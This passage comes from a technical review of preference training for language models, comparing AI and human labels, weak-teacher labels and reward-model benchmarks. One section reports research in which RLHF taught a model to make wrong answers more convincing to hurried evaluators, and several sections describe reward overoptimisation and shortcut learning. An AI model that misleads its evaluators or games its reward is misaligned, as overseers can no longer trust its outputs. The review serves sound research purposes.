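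The labeler was the same model in both cases, so its quality as a judge can't account for the gap. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct grading helps by avoiding the errors of fitting a reward model and by keeping the reward from becoming outdated as the policy changes. The experiment changed both of these and the question put to the labeler at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. An agreement rate on a fixed set of pairs wouldn't reflect any of these three changes.

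On helpful dialogue, the grader and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the rewards could not have carried knowledge from a stronger model. The trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time. A model whose replies vary in quality can improve this way if it recognises the good ones more often than not. When the labeler is much stronger than the policy, developers could instead have it write replies for the policy to imitate. The main comparison doesn't show whether that would have worked as well.

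### Two prompts and the effect of length

Only one experiment in the study directly tests whether higher agreement gives a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies on labels from the large model. For one policy, the labeling prompt only asked which summary was better, and for the other, they used the detailed prompt. Agreement was 76.1% with the simple prompt and 78.0% with the detailed one. Evaluators preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time, a significant difference.

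A two-point difference in agreement apparently had a clear effect here, while the 15-point difference between the large and small labelers had little. But the prompts differed in more than their agreement rates. The detailed prompt told the labeler to consider coherence, accuracy and coverage, so its labels may have rewarded different features. Asking for reasoning may also have made the labeler's probabilities more extreme, which would widen the reward gaps that the policy learns from.

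The reward models ranked the two prompts in the opposite order. The one trained on labels from the simple prompt matched 77.9% of held-out human preferences, and the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt matched 74.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only way to judge a reward model's usefulness is to train a policy on it and have people evaluate the result. They also call for more experiments, since theirs compared only two policies. Win rates against the baseline also varied between rounds of evaluation. Labels from the detailed prompt gave a win rate of 67% in this experiment and 71% in the main one.

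Much of the improvement in summaries was due to length. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 for the policy trained on AI labels and 161 for the one trained on human labels. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a model that uses the ratio of two summaries' lengths to predict which one the evaluator will prefer, then took its prediction for summaries of equal length.

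| Source of reward for summaries | Agreement of labels | Win rate over baseline | After correction for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 73% | 61% |
| Large labeler | 78.0% | 71% | 59% |
| Small labeler | 62.7% | 68% | 59% |
| Small labeler, grading directly | – | 74% | 65% |

Correcting for length shrinks the large labeler's advantage over an even split from 21 points to 9 and removes the difference between the large and small labelers. In the experiment with two prompts, the detailed prompt's win rate falls from 59% to 55%. The correction matters much less on helpful dialogue, where policies trained on either kind of label end up at 61%. It may remove too much, since covering more of the post can make a longer summary better. But its effect suggests that the preferences the labelers shared with the evaluators, and with one another, included a preference for longer text.

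### AlpacaFarm and the value of noisy labels

In an earlier comparison, policies trained on human labels had done better. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which OpenAI's models replace human labelers, so that researchers can try out training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. To validate it, they trained some policies on simulated labels and others on crowdworkers' labels, all starting from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and using about 10,000 instructions. They measured win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

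The simulator predicted very well which methods would work. Across eleven systems, the ranking from simulated labels and simulated evaluation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human labels and human evaluation. For the systems that Dubois and colleagues had trained themselves, it was 0.94. These correlations don't show that the two kinds of label train equally good policies, since every policy could be worse with simulated labels without changing the ranking.

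They tested the second claim separately by having crowdworkers evaluate policies trained on each kind of label. All the trained policies in this table used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training labels | Human-rated win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated pool with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| None (supervised baseline) | 44% |

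GPT-4's labels matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker's labels. Despite the similar agreement rates, training on the crowdworkers' labels produced a policy with a win rate five points higher. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap is about twice its own standard error and could be partly due to chance.

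If the gap is real, one likely cause is that the evaluators came from the same group of crowdworkers who had labeled the training data. A policy trained on those labels could learn that group's tastes. The crowdworkers chose the reply containing a list 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated labelers. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets, which gave the policy trained on them less of an advantage with the evaluators. In that study, the policies trained on AI and human labels did equally well.

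The simulated pool consisted of thirteen combinations of model and prompt, and it also agreed with the crowdworkers about 65% of the time. Dubois and colleagues then flipped a quarter of its training labels at random, which lowers agreement to about 57.5% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25) if the flips are independent of everything else. They did this because the simulator otherwise failed to reproduce overoptimisation. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher, but with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt it kept rising. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced a fall, and the flipping mattered more for reproducing overoptimisation than the variety of labelers did.

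GPT-4 also did the evaluation in the GPT-4 case, so the steady rise means only that the replies kept improving by GPT-4's standard. The crowdworkers' evaluation is more informative and also favours the unflipped labels, by 50% to 43%. Training on the flipped labels produced a policy no better than the baseline. Random errors can't reverse a preference when labels are unlimited, but about 10,000 pairs may be too few for the errors to cancel out.

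Dubois and colleagues also measured the two kinds of error separately. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of repeated GPT-4 labels about 10% of the time, while a single crowdworker's label differed from the crowdworkers' majority 35% of the time. But GPT-4's majority label still differed from the crowdworkers' majority label on about a third of pairs. GPT-4's disagreements with people were therefore mostly consistent, while people's disagreements with one another were mostly random, much as Lambert's rule of thumb predicts. Consistent labels are easier for a reward model to learn from a small sample, which may be why GPT-4's labels did fairly well despite their bias.

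The two studies differ too much to infer an agreement threshold between this failure at about 57.5% and Lee and colleagues' success at 62.7%. Lee and colleagues had about nine times as many pairs, a narrower task, and labels that recorded how uncertain the labeler was. In *AlpacaFarm*, a flipped label looked the same as a confident one. Dubois and colleagues also tuned the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy separately for each setting, and it was ten times smaller with simulated labels than with human ones.

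### Later comparisons and mixed labels

More recent studies with human evaluators mostly test only part of this comparison. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses machine labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, rather than from a judge that reads the replies. The researchers compared policies trained on these labels with policies trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. In a small human evaluation, the probe's labels gave the better policy with IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two replies instead of an ever larger one. With DPO, the original labels did. The probe's agreement with the original labels can't explain this reversal, since only the training method changed. The researchers attribute it to DPO's greater sensitivity to label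 noise.

Developers can also combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues did this for summaries by training one reward model on both. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone in the same evaluation, and evaluators had no significant preference between the two policies. Pooling the labels this way does not remove a consistent bias in the AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the AI labels as reflecting different preferences from the human labels and uses a human-labeled sample to correct them. It reports better policies than simple pooling produces.

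Another approach is to use each labeler where it works best. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI labels matched manual ones 78% of the time on open questions but were notably weaker on other kinds of prompt, so it changed the labeling method for those. A single agreement rate would have hidden these differences. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* applies a similar idea during training, using a fast reward model for most comparisons and a judge that needs more compute for those where the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

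A small reward model trained on labels that people and AI systems curate together can agree with human raters about as often as a large AI judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with human raters on 71.0% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74.3% for GPT-4o. The researchers also trained policies against their reward models. These policies did better on automated benchmarks than policies trained against earlier reward models, but human evaluators did not compare them.

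### What a human win rate leaves out

Two policies with a 50% win rate against each other may still behave differently. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they found cases where the policy trained on human labels invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, and the one trained on AI labels did not. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the post. In a follow-up, people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the policies, but 70 examples could easily be too few to detect one.

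Rare failures barely affect a win rate. Suppose two policies are evenly matched except that one gives a dangerous reply on 1% of prompts and loses all of those comparisons. Its win rate is 49.5%. Even with 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so an evaluation would almost certainly report the two as equal.

The treatment of ties also affects how human and AI judgments compare. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, human annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Four AI judges, also by majority vote, preferred the trained policy on 63.3% and the original on 13.3%. The AI judges chose the trained policy more often, but with ties left out, it won 85% of the human comparisons and 83% of the AI ones.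 Lee and colleagues allowed no ties, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one in their figures.

Human raters also have preferences unrelated to quality. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers gave the 7-billion-parameter policy a win rate of 55%, slightly above ChatGPT's 53%. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to length, since they had told ChatGPT to keep its replies short and the crowdworkers chose the longer reply 62% of the time. With their own policies, choosing the best of sixteen replies by reward raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, and PPO produced even longer replies.

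A more serious problem is that evaluators may not notice when a reply is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with known answers so that they could check the evaluators as well as the model. One task was to answer questions about long stories and argue for the answer, and the other was to write short programs. Rewards for the story answers came from models of human judgement, and rewards for the programs came from two simple tests that imitated the evaluators' quick checks. Evaluators had three minutes to assess an answer and ten to assess a program.

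After training, the share of outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. Wen and colleagues then looked at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In one of the two story setups, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

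In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this happened under normal conditions. They found that the code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so training could reward a convincing argument but had almost no way to reward a correct answer. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three setups with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two setups, though they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

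Wen and colleagues reply, in another version of the critique, that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They also say they withheld the stories on purpose, since people with little time can't check a long text either. The original result is therefore good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when neither the policy nor the reward has access to the facts, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a well-built pipeline.

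Where it does happen, it affects the agreement rate as well as the win rate. In the programming task, evaluators misjudged 31% of programs before training and 46% after it. A judge that labeled every program correctly would have agreed with the evaluators on 69% of programs before training and only 54% after it, although the judge had not changed.

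## How much of the gain comes from a stronger teacher

A strong model can help train a weaker one, the policy, either as a teacher that writes replies for it to imitate or as a critic that chooses the better of two replies. Around 2023, many open pipelines used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic. When the feedback step improved the policy, researchers usually credited the feedback. But this step was also the first to use GPT-4, so the gain could have come from switching to a stronger model rather than from learning from preferences.

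### Imitating the critic

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using the same model in both roles. The prompts were about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. The researchers started from pre-trained models in the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

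In the feedback pipeline, each policy first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's replies on 10% of the prompts, since more examples helped little. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 or Claude compared a reply from GPT-3.5 with one from the policy, and the policy then trained on these choices with DPO. The same critic evaluated each policy by comparing its replies with Davinci003's on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark.

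Feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4 as critic, where the gain was much smaller. But for every base model, policies trained only to imitate the critic's own replies did as well as the feedback-trained policies or better. When the critic also wrote the example replies in the feedback pipeline, feedback added little or nothing to imitation alone.

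The apparent value of GPT-4's feedback fell from over 10 points to about zero in that last experiment because the supervised baseline had improved, not because GPT-4 was a worse critic. A policy's gain over its baseline therefore doesn't measure the quality of the labels alone, since it also depends on which teacher was used to train the baseline.

The gain also depends on the base model. Llama 7B had gained little from feedback, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether its own replies were the cause. They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B each on the preference data made with the other's replies. The table shows win rates against Davinci003.

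| Model trained | Data with Llama 7B's replies | Data with Mistral 7B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Switching the model changed the win rate by 23.5 points, and switching the data changed it by 2.6 points. The smaller change could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The training algorithm also made a large difference. Sharma and colleagues fitted a reward model to the pairs for Mistral 7B, and it matched GPT-4's choice on 84% of held-out pairs. Training against it with PPO raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 points for DPO on the same pairs. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their small computing budget limited PPO's gains.

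### Accurate labels on weak replies

Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem to explain why imitation can do better. In the simulation, a policy repeatedly chooses one of 100 possible replies, ranked by their true reward. The teacher's replies cluster around the 80th percentile and the starting policy's around the 40th.

One policy learns by imitating 500,000 of the teacher's replies. The other is the starting policy reweighted using a Bradley-Terry reward model, computed exactly at an optimisation strength of β = 10. That reward model is fitted to 500,000 pairs of the starting policy's replies, each labelled using the true reward. The reweighted policy improves on the starting policy but ends up well below the one that imitated the teacher, even though its labels came from the true reward.

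Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the starting policy's replies follow a bell curve centred on rank 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and the reward r rises by 0.02 per rank. Multiplying this curve by e^(βr) keeps its width and moves its centre up by β × 0.02 × 5². At β = 10 that is 5 ranks, so the policy ends up around rank 45. A million replies sampled from the starting policy would include about 30 above rank 60 and almost certainly none above rank 70, so no label covers the kind of reply the teacher writes.

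Moving the centre to rank 80 would take β = 80, and the reward model would have to extrapolate far beyond its data. If the standard deviation were 15 instead, β = 10 would bring the average to about 81, level with the teacher. Sharma and colleagues likewise note that feedback could beat imitation if the starting policy sometimes produced better replies than the teacher. More accurate labels would not help the narrower policy, because it produces no excellent replies for the critic to choose.

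In the simulation, both replies in each pair come from the starting policy, whereas in the experiments one came from the teacher. The explanation still applies when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, because GPT-4 could only choose between a GPT-3.5 reply and the policy's own. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs did contain excellent replies, yet feedback added almost nothing to the gain from imitation.

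*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests a reason. It predicts that DPO approximates imitation of the chosen replies when those replies are fixed in advance and the rejected ones come from the current policy. If GPT-4 usually preferred its own reply to the policy's, training on its feedback mostly repeated what the policy had already learned by imitation. Sharma and colleagues' setup doesn't match these conditions exactly, because they drew the policy's replies before DPO began and didn't refresh them.

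### Distillation on the policy's own replies

Besides imitation and preference labels, a policy can learn from a strong model through on-policy distillation. The policy writes the replies and the teacher gives feedback on them, for instance by supplying the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with imitation and with DPO on fixed pairs of teacher replies, neither of which necessarily uses anything the current policy writes.

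In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is the policy with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. Training on the policy's own replies did substantially better than training on replies the teacher wrote. The same teacher can therefore produce policies of different quality, depending on who wrote the replies used in training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a policy towards a teacher with higher average reward is not guaranteed to improve the policy. Common methods compare the policy's and teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in a reply but ignore how an early choice affects where the two will disagree later, so training can settle on a policy worse than the best available. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that, with several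 teachers, on-policy distillation can preserve a confident expert's preference when the other teachers are indifferent, but misleading feedback can lead it to suppress correct replies.

### How far the finding extends

The evaluation in Sharma and colleagues could be biased towards either method. GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, so the feedback-trained policies had learned from the evaluator's own preferences, which makes their failure to beat imitation more striking. But an AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own, which would help policies trained to imitate GPT-4. Human evaluators would have avoided both biases.

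The models date from 2023, and the task was general instruction-following. The result may not carry over to harmlessness, because a comparison shows what to avoid more directly than an example of a good reply does. Sharma and colleagues suggest AI feedback as a cheap way to instil safe behaviour. They also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback, since a hurried person may write a worse reply than the one they would choose from a pair.

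Developers of the most capable models often have no stronger model to imitate, so they need to know whether AI feedback works without one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies improved when the labeler was the same size as the policy, and even when it was the same checkpoint the policy started from.

### Labels from a much smaller model

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a labeler with 125 million parameters to train policies with 1.3 to 13 billion. They split about 100,000 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset in half. They trained the small model on one half with DPO, then used its implicit reward to pick the better reply in each pair of the other half. Each policy first learned to imitate the replies the small model had chosen and then trained on its labels with DPO. For comparison, they trained other policies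 on the human labels for the same pairs.

The small model agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs. A gold judge, a reward model built on Mistral 7B, scored the policies trained on each set of labels. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored 4.84 with the small model's labels and 4.63 with human labels, and larger policies showed a similar pattern. Over five more splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the results support a tie better than a win for the small model's labels. The win rate was also close to 50% when GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, but no humans evaluated the policies.

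The size of the labeler made little difference. Labels from models with 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained in the same way, produced policies that scored 4.78 and 4.91. Labels from GPT-4, which was only prompted, led to a score of 4.52. The small model did better than GPT-4 because it was trained on tens of thousands of human choices from the same dataset, so this experiment removes the stronger model but still depends on human supervision.

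Tao and Li then varied the errors in the labels. The table gives the gold scores of 1.3-billion-parameter policies trained on the different sets. The same model scored about 2.2 without fine-tuning.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels, 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only pairs where the small model disagreed with people | 0% | 4.01 |
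| Only the randomly flipped pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

Policies trained on labels with identical agreement rates differed by almost a point. Random errors did more damage than the small model's errors, although in theory errors that follow a pattern should do more. This happened because many of the small model's apparent errors were near ties or mistakes in the human labels. On pairs where it agreed with people, the reply it chose scored 2.27 points higher on average than the one it rejected. Its choice scored only 0.36 points lower on average when it disagreed with them, and scored higher on 44% of those pairs.

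Random flips fall on clear cases as often as on close ones. The gold judge scored the reply that people chose 1.52 points higher on average than the other reply. Flipping 39.4% of the labels at random shrinks this gap to about 0.32 (1.52 × (0.606 − 0.394)), but with the small model's labels it is still 1.23. Errors that follow a pattern therefore do little harm when they fall mostly on close calls.

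Some of the improvement came from imitating replies from the dataset rather than from preference training. When Tao and Li skipped the imitation step, the policy trained on the small model's labels scored 3.83 instead of 4.84, so imitation accounted for about one point of the total gain of 2.6.

### Weak replies that still improve a policy

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from replies worse than its own, so imitation cannot explain all of the gain. They propose that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between the two replies, which they call the delta, and much less on how good either reply is.

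In a simple test, the only measure of quality was the number of bold section headings in a reply. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model normally wrote 5.9 of them. After imitating replies with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and using pairs whose replies had the same number of headings left it at about 6. The policy had learned to write more headings, and the pairs set no upper limit. A consistent preference for slightly longer or more flattering replies could have the same effect.

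Geng and colleagues ran a realistic test on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished its imitation training. Its developers had built its preference data from the replies of models with up to 72 billion parameters and had paid around $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues instead used replies from two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labeled the larger model's reply as better.

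| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Original pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B, labeled by size | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose replies the policy was trained to prefer, averaged 57.5 on these benchmarks, well below the policy. The size rule doesn't use the text of the replies, yet its labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs. Switching to GPT-4o's labels made no clear difference to the policy's average.

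Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let a_c and a_r be the cosines of this angle for the better and the worse teacher, and a₀ the cosine for the policy. Training moves the policy along the difference between the two teachers' directions. This difference has a component a_c − a_r towards the correct direction, which is positive whenever the preferred teacher is better, however bad both are. The policy improves, if training stops at the right time, when

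(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ · s

where s measures how far the teachers' difference also points towards the policy's existing errors. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers and 0.8 for the policy, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so s must be below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, the errors of unrelated models are almost perpendicular, which keeps s small. The proof gives no such assurance when the teachers' difference reinforces a bias that the policy already has.

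These results seem to contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, because training the model to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's replies gave larger gains than training it to imitate a 72-billion-parameter model's replies. A likely reason is that Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained to imitate replies from people and GPT-4o, while Sharma and colleagues started from models with no such training. Imitating a strong teacher may produce most of the early gain and then stop helping.

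*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter policy on replies from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The policy had already completed its imitation training. Training it further to imitate Qwen3-32B's replies lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO instead, to make it prefer the same replies to those of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, raised its average from 70.3 to 72.9.

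The developers also tried to improve their AI-judged data by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and using more capable models to write the replies. The new data gave no gain over their older preference dataset and even made the policy worse. They suspect the replies had become too similar in quality. They found it critical to include weaker models and to use the worst reply as the rejected one. This also makes the pairs easier to label, which would probably raise a judge's agreement rate.

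### When the pairs reveal who wrote them

Labeling replies by the size of their author has an obvious weakness, since the two models may differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for it. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's replies that have some irrelevant feature, and p_r the share for the smaller model. A rule that looks only at this feature picks out the chosen reply with accuracy

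1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its replies and the smaller one in 20%. A rule that chooses the reply with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, will pick the larger model's reply 85% of the time. The policy can then fit most of the labels by learning to use bold text. More data doesn't help, because every pair has one reply from each model.

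Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different replies. Data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet policies trained on single pairs learned to rank the chosen reply above the rejected one much more accurately, which suggests they had found a shortcut. In one dataset, a classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated the chosen replies from the rejected ones. Drawing replies from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of the four policies tested, but the results stayed well below those with judged data.

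This conflicts with Geng and colleagues, who found that their size-labeled pairs matched the judged data on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model too. The studies used different policies, pairs of Qwen models and benchmarks, and neither isolates the cause. Other work has found single pairs useful in some cases but not others. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to its 3-billion-parameter counterpart lowered a stronger policy's score on one benchmark by 1.3 points.

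In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that pairs from two weak models improved an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics about as much as checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. They also trained the policy on each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers in the chosen and rejected solutions. Its mathematics score rose slightly in every case, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They infer that much of what the policy learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. A simpler possibility is that some of the gain comes from preference training on such solutions whatever the labels, although reversing the labels did remove the gain in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

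Training details unrelated to preferences can also decide the outcome. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused a preference dataset from Olmo 3 to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than its supervised baseline. The cause appeared to be a mechanism that spreads work evenly among the experts, since it had changed the top expert for 54% of tokens during DPO. With the mechanism switched off, that figure fell to 5%, and training on the same labels improved the replies without harming the model's reasoning.

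## Does a reward model's accuracy predict the policy it trains?

Lee and colleagues had only two policies for testing whether higher agreement gives better training results. Other researchers have compared many reward models, in one case more than a hundred. They measure each model's accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the labels on a set of pairs. They then use each model to train a policy or select responses, and check whether the more accurate models give better policies. Accuracy reliably separates very bad reward models from decent ones, but it is much less useful for choosing among the decent ones, especially for reinforcement learning.

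### Policy regret and rank correlation

Policy regret is the quality lost by training on an imperfect reward. It compares the trained policy with the best policy that the true reward could have produced at the same distance from the starting point. Nobody can compute that best policy for a language model, so Xueru Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, train a second policy on the gold judge with the same settings. They then calculate how much of its gain the first policy achieves:

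share of gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π_gold) − J(π₀))

J is a policy's average score from the gold judge. If training with the gold judge raises J from 2 to 5, but training with the reward model raises it only to 4, the share of the gain is 2/3. A lower share means higher regret.

To see whether accuracy predicts this share, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the n reward models by accuracy and again by policy result, and take the difference d between each one's two ranks:

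ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if ranking the reward models by accuracy and by policy quality gives the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. With five reward models, swapping first with second and third with fourth gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Pearson's correlation uses the actual values instead of the ranks, so one extreme reward model can make it high. Both statistics are imprecise in small samples. With nine reward models, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9.

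### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

Xueru Wen and colleagues built ten reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each then served as the gold judge for the other nine. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of labeled pairs. They optimised the same Llama model on the benchmark's 2,733 prompts, once by best-of-N with 1,280 candidates and once by PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

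The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls this relationship weak, which seems to understate it, but reward models of similar accuracy did produce policies with quite different regret. With PPO, the policy from the most accurate reward model had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, where always ranking first would give 1 and always ranking second would give 0.5.

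This design probably favours accuracy, because the reward models differed mainly in random noise. If a reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, accuracy alone determines how much of a rise in reward is real. The relationship that the paper derives can be written as:

real share of the rise in reward = cos²(180° × accuracy)

The share is about 10% at 60% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%, but some of the reward models were far from this curve. As best-of-N selection became stronger, true quality hardly dropped with one gold judge but dropped for nearly every reward model with another, although the accuracies were similar.

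Accuracy also predicts policy quality less well when developers test the reward model on different prompts from those they train the policy with, as they usually do. Xueru Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts. With PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality fell steadily as that share rose. Best-of-N results were less affected.

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the type of prompt. With best-of-N, results on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths pairs and 0.24–0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of pair. With PPO, the correlation with accuracy on maths pairs was only 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for safety pairs. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, whereas PPO updates one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on one category can change the replies in another.

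A moderate penalty for moving away from the starting policy seemed to make PPO more predictable, raising the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.67. However, the main experiment found a correlation of 0.61 with no penalty, so much of that increase could be due to chance.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that differ in more realistic ways. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

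The researchers used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 replies and 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Both experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-16 results. The table shows the 17 reward models used for PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used to evaluate the trained policies.

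| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

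Among the nine reward models in the first row, those with higher benchmark scores did not produce better policies. The model that scored 55.5 produced the best policy, which scored 60.7, while the model that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The rank correlation for these nine is about −0.3, but the policies' scores are so close that their order may be due to chance. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good. They report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide a later decline from overoptimisation.

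The three Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark and best-of-16 results of the 17, yet they barely improved the policy when used with PPO. They are closely related to the others, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pre-trained model and differ only in later training. Changing the penalty weight didn't close the gap. Reward models in the study tended to score replies from their own base model's family slightly higher, but the paper doesn't establish whether this is the cause.

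Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Most of that correlation comes from one reward model that scored 6.1 and ruined the policy trained with it. Without that model the correlation is 0.21, and the rank correlation across all 17 is about zero.

Best-of-N results are easier to predict than PPO results because best-of-N uses a reward model much as the benchmark does, to pick one reply from a small fixed set, while PPO keeps producing new replies in response to the reward. The high best-of-N correlation also depends on the choice of policy. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak one because stronger models too often got most of their 16 replies right, so the reward model's choice made little difference.

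### Policies judged by people

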